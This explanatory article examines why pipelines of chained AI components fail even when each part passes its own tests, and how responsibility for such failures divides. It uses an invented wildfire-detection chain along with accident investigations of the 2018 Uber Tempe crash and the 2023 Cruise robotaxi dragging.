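# Responsibility for failures in pipelines of chained AI components

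## What is a pipeline of AI components, and what does validating one part show?

An AI pipeline is a chain of models or programs in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. Each model or program is a component and usually has its own tests. Earlier components are upstream of later ones, and the later ones are downstream. The point where one component passes its output to another is an interface. An interface includes the data format and everything the builders on each side take for granted, such as how old an image may be or whether a person will look at an alarm before anyone acts on it.

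Engineers like this arrangement because they can build, test and replace the parts one at a time, but it also makes failures hard to trace. A system failure is a harmful or wrong final result, and it can happen even when every component meets its own requirement.

Many AI systems are pipelines of this kind. In a self-driving car, perception models locate other road users and a planner chooses a path around them. In medical triage, one model may mark suspicious areas on a scan while another moves urgent patients up the doctor's queue. In military targeting, as with the US Maven system, some software picks out objects in surveillance imagery and other software helps staff turn them into targets. In a chain of language-model agents, one model might write a plan, a second write code from it and a third review the code. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026), which presents a method for tracing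 faults through such chains, describes a railway example. A detector finds objects along the track, and when it labels one a speed sign, a second model reads the limit. If the detector misses the sign, the second model does not run.

### A wildfire watch in three stages

Suppose that a fire agency runs a wildfire watch with three components.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
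| Detector | Images from hilltop cameras | Alarms, each with an image, a camera, a time and a score for how much the image looks like smoke |
| Selector | The alarms, with weather, a map of houses and a list of permitted burns | The alarms that deserve a response, most urgent first |
| Assigner | The selected fires, with their places and sizes, and the crews' positions and rest hours | An order for each crew: where to go and when |

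The agency is invented, but the stages have real counterparts. California's camera network does the detector's job. According to CBS News' *Cal Fire scores successes using A.I. to spot wildfires*, the cameras turn full circle every two minutes and the software draws a red box around anything that has changed since the last image. A person at a dispatch centre then checks whether the change is smoke, dust or mist, and sends crews if it is smoke. Security Today's *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (2026) reports that the network has more than 1,200 cameras.

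So in California the selector is a person. *WildfireVLM* (Ayanzadeh, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives much of that work to a model. A detector finds smoke and fire in satellite images, and a language model turns the detections into risk assessments and a prioritised list of recommended responses. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) describes an assigner for the last stage. Given a set of fires and a set of crews, it predicts how each fire would grow with more or fewer crews on it, then plans the suppression of every fire and a route for every crew. This last stage is still research. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) quotes a US Wildland Fire Service official saying that fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action".

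A few teams have tried to automate the whole chain, including the firefighting. According to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*, the XPRIZE Wildfire competition required finalists to find a high-risk fire in an area of 1,000 square kilometres and suppress it within ten minutes, without human help and without disturbing decoy fires. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* reports that at the 2026 finals in Alaska, the defence company Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires, and nobody won the grand prize.

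The interfaces in the table deserve as much attention as the components. Boussioux and colleagues' model needs each fire's burned area and its growth since the last report, but a camera alarm is a rectangle in a picture. Converting the alarm into those figures is at present partly a human job. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that trained personnel may still have to work out exactly where a suspected fire is. The detector also depends on people in a less visible way. ALERTCalifornia, the university programme behind the cameras, restricts its AI tool to authorised and trained emergency staff, so the detector's builders can count on a competent person looking at each alarm. An agency that replaced that person with a selector model would remove a check the builders relied on, even if it left the detector's code unchanged.

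### What a pass establishes

Component validation means testing one component alone against its own requirement, with its own test data, metrics and pass marks. For the detector, the requirement might be to flag any smoke visible in an image, and the test set might hold 1,000 images with smoke and 1,000 without. The metrics could be recall, the share of smoke images that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of clear images that it flags. The pass marks might be at least 95% for recall and at most 1% for false alarms. A detector that flags 970 of the smoke images and 8 of the clear ones passes.

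*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in industry. It studies an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The detector is a small pipeline in which one neural network proposes suspicious patches of an infrared image and a second scores each patch. The engineers ran the algorithm over long flight recordings that contained no fires, and set the alarm threshold so that the average false-alarm rate met the operational requirement. They then used random trials to find how faint a fire could be and still score above the threshold. Since real fires at the right moment are scarce, a simulator adds artificial ones to real fire-free backgrounds. It puts them directly in the patches that the second network scores, so the trials don't test whether the first network would have found them.

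Passing such a test supports the fairly narrow claim that, on inputs like those in the test set, the component will on average do about as well as it did on the test. Each part of that claim needs qualification.

"About this well" depends on how many independent cases the test contains. With 1,000 unrelated smoke images, a measured recall of 97% is good to within about one percentage point either way. But smoke images come in bunches. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested general-purpose AI models on 112 frames with smoke and 84 without, and all 196 came from just 17 fires. They therefore treated the fire, and not the frame, as the unit when they worked out their margins of error. (The six main models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke frames unaided, which would fail most pass marks.)

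It can be hard to tell which images are "like those in the test set", because a test set can have quirks that nobody intended. In one arm of the same study, each model also received an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera for comparison. In the first version of the test, the earlier frame came 9 to 30 minutes before the clear frames but 44 to 80 minutes before the smoky ones. A program that only measured how much the picture had changed could exploit this difference, and it classified 73% of 168 frames correctly. When Zhao and colleagues evened out the time gaps, its accuracy on those frames fell to 54%, close to chance, so much of the first score had come from the timing. Synthetic images carry a similar risk. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (2025) reports that two models trained on synthetic smoke did so much worse on real wildfire images that using the synthetic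 data directly was impractical.

A component that works well on average can still fail on particular inputs. Refaeli and colleagues searched for such failures using formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input in a range instead of testing a sample. They took fires bright enough to count as detectable based on the ordinary trials, and let position, brightness and sensor blur vary within realistic limits. For 212 of 2,011 backgrounds, the verification software found a combination that pushed the score below the alarm threshold. It proved that no such combination existed for 548, and ran out of time on the other 1,251. They also checked whether making a fire brighter could ever lower its score, and found that it could for 877 of the 2,011 backgrounds. The lower score may still clear the threshold, so the fire is not necessarily missed, but few people would expect this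 behaviour from a component with good average performance.

### What a pass leaves open

The largest gap concerns what the upstream component sends. Take the selector. Its makers test it on a file of old alarms and measure how many of the real fires among them it keeps. In symbols, they estimate

P(kept | real fire, alarm from the test file),

while the agency depends on

P(kept | real fire, alarm from this detector).

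The two are equal only if this detector's alarms resemble the test file in every respect that affects the selector. The selector's test cannot show whether they do, because it did not involve the detector. The difference may be large. If each of 1,200 cameras takes one image every two minutes, the network produces 864,000 images a day, nearly all of them clear. A detector that just meets a 1% limit on false alarms would then send the selector more than 8,000 false alarms a day. A test file of past alarms, half of them genuine, is a poor guide to how the selector would handle these.

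The assigner has the same problem one step later. Boussioux and colleagues built their model of fire growth from 8,336 daily records of US fires. They removed days without growth and days on which a fire grew by more than about 4,000 acres, and they say the result describes ordinary active fires, not extreme ones. Those exclusions are sensible for planning crews over several days. But if the selector passes on a fire that is in its first hour or growing explosively, the assigner gets a case unlike those its predictions are based on, and its plan may still look normal.

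Some fires never appear in the first component's input. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) compares where 817 fires started in 2024 with the positions of ALERTCalifornia's cameras. Only 49.8% began within 10 kilometres of a camera, and 92.8% within a more optimistic 32 kilometres. These are upper limits on what the network could catch, because they assume a camera sees everything inside its radius. A detector with 97% recall finds 97% of the smoke in its test images, but that figure doesn't count fires that no camera can see, such as one behind a ridge.

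A component can also perform poorly when tested alone but work well in the full pipeline. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector followed by filters that discard doubtful detections. On single images, the filters cut the share of fires found from 89.7% to 53.6%. But the designers meant the filters to work with a later step that confirms an alarm over several frames of video. With that step in place, the system caught 23 of 24 fire videos, and its false alarms on harmless clips fell from 52% to 4%. The images and videos came from different collections, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but judging the filters by the single-image result alone would have meant rejecting a useful component.

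A good result at one stage is also weak evidence of how well another stage will work, even if the same model performs both. Zhao and colleagues also had their models predict how many people would be working on a fire the next day. None of the six main models beat the simple rule of repeating today's number, and the researchers concluded that a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the next. An agency that used one language model for all three stages would still need to validate each stage separately, and those validations would not test the interfaces between stages.

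### Three senses of responsibility

When the wildfire watch misses a fire, people will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: being a cause, having a duty that comes with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For pipelines, it is convenient to regroup these into three.

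Causal responsibility concerns what produced the failure. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. A failure can have several such causes, and software can be one of them. Assurance responsibility belongs to whoever had to show beforehand that the failure would not happen. It is one of the duties that come with a role, so only a person or an organisation can hold it. Answerability belongs to whoever must explain the failure, pay for it or be punished for it, and it covers both legal liability and moral blame.

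Suppose smoke rises at dusk from a canyon below a village. The detector flags it but gives it a low score because the plume is thin. The selector then drops the alarm. Its makers had validated it on daytime alarms, where a faint smudge with a low score was nearly always dust. The assigner never receives the alarm, so it sends the nearest crew elsewhere. The duty dispatcher's screen has a list of dropped alarms, but several hundred are added each night and the dispatcher does not open it. By morning the fire has destroyed twelve houses.

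The first cause to consider is the selector, which dropped the alarm for a real fire. By Porter and colleagues' test, the low score was also a cause if a higher score would have got the alarm through, and so was the unread list. Yet the detector met its requirement, and the selector may have met its own, since its pass mark allowed it to lose a small share of real fires.

Responsibility for assurance lay elsewhere, with the integrator, the company the agency had hired to join the components into one system. The selector's makers had promised good performance on daytime alarms and had shown it. The contract required the integrator to show that the selector worked on this detector's alarms at any hour, but it never ran the test. The integrator failed in this duty even if its own code had no faults.

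The villagers will turn to the fire agency. It wrote none of the models, but it ran the service, so it will have to explain itself to them and to any inquiry. That does not settle whether it must also pay. Porter and colleagues point out that causing a harm, or having had a duty to prevent it, is not enough by itself to make someone liable. There will also be pressure to blame the dispatcher, the last person who could have stepped in. On their account, that would be fair only if the dispatcher could practically have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result, which is doubtful with hundreds of dropped alarms a night.

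Responsibility in one sense can also change while the physical events stay the same. Suppose the contract had not mentioned testing the detector and the selector together. The fire would have had the same causes and burned in the same way, but nobody would have had the specific job of running the missing test. Porter and colleagues allow that sometimes the fault is that no one assigned the duty.

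## Why can a pipeline fail when every part has passed its tests?

A wildfire counts as handled if the detector flags it, the selector keeps it and the assigner sends a suitable crew. The chance of all three is

P(flagged) × P(kept | flagged) × P(suitable crew | flagged and kept).

If each of the three factors is 95%, their product is about 86%. Each stage then fails on one fire in twenty, which may well be good enough to pass its test, but the pipeline fails on about one in seven.

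This product rule is exact because each factor after the first covers only the fires that got through the earlier stages. Multiplying the scores from component validation can give a different result, because the fires that reach a stage may be easier or harder for it than the ones in its test. If the selector mostly loses faint plumes, and the detector has already missed most of those, the selector will keep more than 95% of the fires it receives. But big, fast fires are the easiest to spot and the hardest to assign crews to, so the assigner may receive a harder mix of fires and do worse than it did in its test.

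*VERITAS* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that tests medical hypotheses on scans, and reports the team's accuracy both for completed runs and for all runs. With open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), accuracy on one dataset was 15.3 percentage points higher for completed runs, because many analyses never produced a valid answer. Someone who saw only the figure for completed runs would expect too much of the system.

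### False alarms and shared causes

False alarms follow the same arithmetic, and here shared mistakes between two stages do more damage. If 20 of 10,000 camera scenes contain a fire, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 19 of the fires and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless scenes. (The 1% is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues measured rates between 0 and 2.4% for general-purpose models, though those models' recall was far below 95%.) If a selector then keeps 95% of the real fires and rejects 95% of the harmless scenes, about 18 fires and 5 false alarms remain. The selector thus raises precision, the share of alarms that are real, from 16% to 78%.

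The calculation multiplies the two false-alarm rates, 1% and 5%. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) derives the same rule for a two-stage detector under the assumption that the stages err independently once the true answer is fixed. For the wildfire watch, the calculation holds only if the selector is no more likely to give a false alarm on a harmless scene that the detector wrongly flags than on any other harmless scene.

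Fog can break that assumption. Suppose that 5% of harmless scenes are foggy, and that the selector mistakes all fog for smoke but makes no other false alarms. It rejects 95% of a representative sample of harmless scenes, so it passes its test. But the detector has trouble with fog too, and half of its 100 false alarms are foggy scenes. The selector keeps all 50, and precision falls to 27%, even though both components have the same error rates as in their tests.

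| Share of the detector's false alarms that the selector keeps | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 78% |
| 20% | 20 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 27% |
| 100% | 100 | 15% |

In the last row, the selector is slightly worse than having no selector, since it repeats every false alarm and also loses a real fire. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI tools for testing computer security, likewise says that when language models check each other's findings, the check adds nothing if the checker repeats all of the first model's mistakes.

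Several components can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This is a concern for wildfire cameras. *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) notes that SmokeyNet, a detector trained on Californian camera images, produced many false alarms from clouds and haze. Shared data can also be the cause. If the selector and the assigner use the same map of houses, and that map lacks a new housing estate, the selector will rank a fire there too low and the assigner will send its crews elsewhere. Tests that use the same map will miss both errors.

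Buying the components from different companies may help less than hoped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using better models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

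### Inputs that earlier stages have changed

The selector in the fog example would have failed a test on the detector's actual alarms. Fog was rare among ordinary scenes but common among alarms, because the detector had picked out the foggy scenes and passed them on. Any filter changes the mix of inputs in this way. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports on a real filter that was given 249 images of cloth, 20 of which showed a defect. The first stage forwarded all 20, along with 113 of the 229 images of sound cloth. The share of defects nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%. The other 85% of what the second stage received was false alarms, images of sound cloth that the first stage had flagged as possibly defective.

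Upstream mistakes also change the inputs to later stages. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents that carry out a research project from the literature review to the written paper. It scored three agent systems twice, once when each worked through the whole project and once when each did every stage separately, free of its own earlier errors. The systems scored an average of 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points higher when they did the stages separately. The gap ranged from 5.0 to 33.4 points across runs. An assessment that adds up the scores from separate stages would therefore overrate all three systems.

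The change can also come later, when the detector's makers lower its alarm threshold or retrain it. The selector then receives different inputs, though its code and test results stay the same. An operator could notice by comparing each week's alarms with those in the selector's test file, but teams often lack the tools to do this. In four of seven sessions reported in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners described gaps in monitoring between subsystems. One wanted data quality tracked "at each interface, before going to the next".

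### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Recall counts every fire equally, whether it is above a village or on bare rock. A detector can therefore meet a 95% recall requirement while missing the 5% of fires that would do the most harm. This problem comes from the metric, so it would remain even if the test data matched the real inputs perfectly.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in self-driving cars. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard a car would have to brake because of each perception error. On the public nuScenes dataset, one system reported fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer, and the estimated needless braking was about one and a half times as much. On a second dataset, the system with fewer phantom cars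 also caused less braking. Because the estimates come from a formula rather than from driving, and ignore lanes, Kaul and colleagues recommend them for finding cases to examine, not for certifying safety.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same object detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images, fed the results to the same downstream controllers, and compared the decisions. In one scene, the high-resolution image revealed a bus ahead, and the car correctly slowed down. In another, it revealed a bus beside the car's path, but the next step of the calculation placed the bus in the path, and the car braked hard. Detection had improved in both scenes. Across several datasets and controllers, 34% to 62% of the upgrades to high resolution that affected the decision made it worse. These figures cover only single decisions, and a car that briefly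 brakes by mistake may correct itself a moment later.

How much a better component helps also depends on what comes after it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a published detector to a new car's cameras and roughly doubled its detection score, from 0.204 to 0.405. With one planner, the share of simulated driving events that went well rose from 76.3% to 82.4%. With another, it fell from 59.4% to 58.9%. The second planner did slightly better with one imperfect detector (60.7%) than with the true positions of all objects (56.8%).

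Ordinary detection scores still have some value despite these results. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car and compared their detection scores with how well the car drove. The correlation was 0.81 for the standard score and 0.85 for a variant made for driving. Scores based on how far detection errors changed the planner's route did worse, at 0.70 to 0.78. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) had introduced that kind of measure, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objected that the change in a plan does not precisely reflect how much worse the plan becomes. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and averages over many routes can hide individual scenes where a better detection led to a worse decision. Ordinary scores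 seem good enough for choosing between detectors for a given planner, but they are weak evidence that the planner will be safe with the chosen detector.

A planner's test score can also improve while its driving gets worse. Developers often test a planner in "open loop", comparing its planned path with a recorded drive without having the car follow the plan. In a "closed-loop" test, the car follows the plan, so each decision affects the next situation. Zhu and colleagues gave one planner further training that raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

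They traced this to a mismatch between what the score measures and how the car uses the plan. The score covers a path of several seconds, while the car drives only about the first half-second before it plans again. The trained planner began each path about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going, and every new plan added to the speed. This fault has little effect on the score. When Zhu and colleagues made the start of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. On a public benchmark the same kind of training did no harm, so the size of the effect depends on the setting. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) is also more encouraging. It found that newer open-loop scores ranked driving methods much as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it had complete data for only eight methods.

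### Information lost at the handover

Components often pass on an answer without the probability that it is correct. For example, the selector might send the assigner reports of two fires. The first report puts 100 houses at risk and has a 30% chance of being real, while the second puts 40 houses at risk and has a 95% chance. The expected number of houses in danger is 30 for the first and 38 for the second, so a single crew should go to the second. But if the interface carries only the location and the number of houses, the assigner will send the crew to the first, even though the selector estimated both probabilities correctly and the assigner made the best use of the data it had.

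In Cong and Luong's experiments, the interface was a list of objects with confidence scores above 0.25, so the controller received the same input for a doubtful object at 0.24 as for an empty road. In the 2015 Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues had already warned about passing predictions as bare numbers. They argued that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how to use it.

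Facts, as well as uncertainty, get lost between stages. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the effect on accuracy in chains of language-model calls. They split mathematical problem-solving into four stages and ran 200 problems through two versions of the chain, with the same model and instructions in both. In the first version, each stage saw only the previous stage's output, while in the second it also saw the original problem. Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version, 55.5% in the second, and 79.5% in a single call without stages.

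The first stage was instructed to list the numerical quantities and the question. A stage can do that perfectly and still omit the relationships between the quantities, which a later stage needs. In a three-stage version, the researchers instructed the stage that wrote the list to include "every relationship stated between them", and the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. To check whether the longer input alone might have helped, they also tried adding a copy of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out, which recovered none of the loss.

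On the same type of problem, 17 of 20 models showed a clear loss in the four-stage pipeline. The models had at most 24 billion parameters, and the much larger leading commercial models may lose less. Newer small models still lost a good deal. Gemma-4-12B, for example, solved 86.5% of the problems in one call but lost 37 percentage points at the interfaces.

### Selecting the highest scores

The selector and the assigner both pick extremes, such as the most dangerous fire or the most useful crew, and this creates a bias even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose that ten fires will each burn 20 hectares in the next hour, and that the selector's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 hectares. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 35 hectares, and with 1,000 such fires the highest will average about 52. In general, the top estimate is too high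 by σ × m(N) on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026), which sets out this formula, also shows that if one of ten estimators is perfect, its estimate is the highest only when the other nine all err on the low side, about once in 500 times. An agency that ranked alarms from ten different detectors by their scores would thus tend to favour alarms from the noisier detectors.

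Real fires differ, so a high score usually carries some information, but part of it is still luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the correction. If 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise, a candidate that scores 10 points above the average is really only 6 points above it, on average. The selector's validation would not reveal this bias, because it averages over all fires and the bias appears only among those the selector picks.

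Estimates of an assigner's own performance can be distorted in the same way. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied algorithms that send refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. They built a simulation in which no assignment could do better than a random one. When they used predictions to judge the algorithm's choices, as published studies had done, employment appeared to rise by around 60%. The algorithm had picked matches with overly optimistic predictions, and the same errors then inflated the assessment.

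Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the prediction model is accurate and well calibrated. Using a second model, trained on separate data, to evaluate the assignments may not prevent it either, because the two models can share a bias. The method is widespread. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on it. Refugee matching may still work in practice. After hearing the criticism, one team in that field established gains with a method that does not depend on predicted outcomes.

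### Components tuned to upstream errors

Suppose the detector has always reported plumes at twice their true area. The selector learned from these reports, so it treats a reported two hectares as one. When the detector's makers fix the fault, the detector does better on its own test, but the selector now underestimates every fire by half. Sculley and colleagues described this problem in 2015. A model may have adapted to a badly calibrated input, and it will then make errors if that input is corrected without notice.

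Sculley and colleagues also described a more deliberate version, the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Later it adds a third to correct the second. Each addition is quick and may pass its test, but each depends on the particular errors of the models before it. This can create what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

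One might expect retraining to fix this, and in the plume example it would. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found a case in which it did not. Their pipeline estimated distances from pairs of camera images and used them to find cars. They improved the distance model, cutting its average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on its own measure, and retrained the car detector on the new output. The detector's score still fell, from 39.91 to 38.75. The new distance model was better at close range and worse far away, where most of the cars were. With perfect distances, the detector scored 68.06, so better inputs could help a great deal, but only if they were better in the right places. (Others have seen a similar effect without retraining, as when *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) showed a corrected object detector leading to a worse image caption.)

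A drop of about one point is small, and Wu and colleagues note that upstream improvements often do help downstream. But an agency that installs a better detector without retesting the selector and the assigner can't know whether the pipeline has improved or got worse, even if the detector did well on its own tests.

### When a chain corrects errors

Many upstream errors do no harm. Between 65% and 93% of the perception errors that Kaul and colleagues examined fell below their thresholds for serious braking or steering, depending on the system and the type of error. In one set of 3,376 driving frames, Cong and Luong found that the sharper image affected the quality of the braking decision in only 273. Multiplying component accuracies would count each of these harmless errors as a system failure.

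An early stage can also protect a later one. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a second model performed well when the researchers corrupted the images, mainly because the first stage kept those images from reaching it. The second model's own robustness contributed little, so that performance would not carry over to a system without the first stage.

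Later stages can also repair mistakes if they have the information they need. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage of a four-stage mathematics pipeline. The fault clearly hurt three of the four models they tested. When each stage saw only the previous output, these models kept between 23% and 37% of their fault-free accuracy. When the later stages could also see the original problem, these models kept about 70%.

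The same condition applied to an agent whose only job was to inspect the others' work. An inspector that could see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more than one that could not. On two of the four models, the inspector that could not see the problem did not change the outcome of any question. In the wildfire watch, the selector receives the camera image with each alarm, so it may notice that the smoke is fog. The assigner receives only places and sizes, so it cannot tell fog from fire and will send a crew to either.

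## What have accident investigators found in systems built from several automated parts?

Investigators have reconstructed a few failures of automated pipelines in detail, sometimes to the hundredth of a second. In three of the best documented cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023; and a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003.

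Accident reports usually name one main cause and then list the conditions that helped cause the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls these the probable cause and the contributing factors. In its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the board explains that it does not assign fault or blame, and that US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

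### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The car's radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) fed a classifier that labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The next stage predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions, and a planner then set the car's steering and speed. The car's data show each stage's output for the woman.

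| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the next lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
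| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, and a plan to slow gently |

The sensors detected a woman crossing the road early enough for the car to stop. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed that she would travel along the lane she was in. Her positions over several seconds would have shown that she was crossing, but the prediction stage never had them all at once.

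Uber's engineers built in the pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than they allowed, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, but it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

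The pause protected the car against false alarms, one kind of upstream error, but made late detection more dangerous. It probably mattered less than the seconds already lost. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 34 mph, because the limits also restricted how quickly braking could build up.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research in the UK also staged the crash on a test track, where a standard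 Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun sending out one operator per car instead of two. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

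The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

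It is hard to say whether any of the software broke its own requirements. The classifier was wrong never to label the woman a pedestrian, but the NTSB does not mention any required accuracy. The car recorded no sensor or system failures. The software was designed to discard old positions, pause before braking and then slow gently. The clearest breach of a rule was by the operator, who used a phone at the wheel despite Uber's ban.

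### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 mph, stopped on top of her, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations of the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes.

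The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for about 36 seconds. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planner only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, so a likely crash in the next lane did not make it slow down.

After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact because it had detected something in the space ahead. The software then had to identify the type of collision, partly from the objects it had been tracking just before impact. By then the woman was so close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

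After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but its programmed response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car moved off less than a tenth of a second after stopping. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped again only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatched wheel speeds as a malfunction.

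Exponent identified the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of the dragging, and the map error as a contributing factor. It attributed the robotaxi's initial collision with the woman to the Nissan throwing her into the robotaxi's path, with the robotaxi's failure to anticipate this as a contributing factor. For the accident as a whole, Exponent considered it "not possible to assign a single root cause". The software's label for the woman changed, as in the Uber crash, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because the software responded in the same way to any object that wasn't a vehicle.

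Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults, but the map and the collision classification were both wrong. The published version of its report leaves out many technical details to protect Cruise's business information, so readers can't tell whether either error broke a requirement. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a safety engineer's review of the two investigations, Koopman (2024) argues that the absence of faults shows the need to look also for "functional insufficiencies", cases in which a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation.

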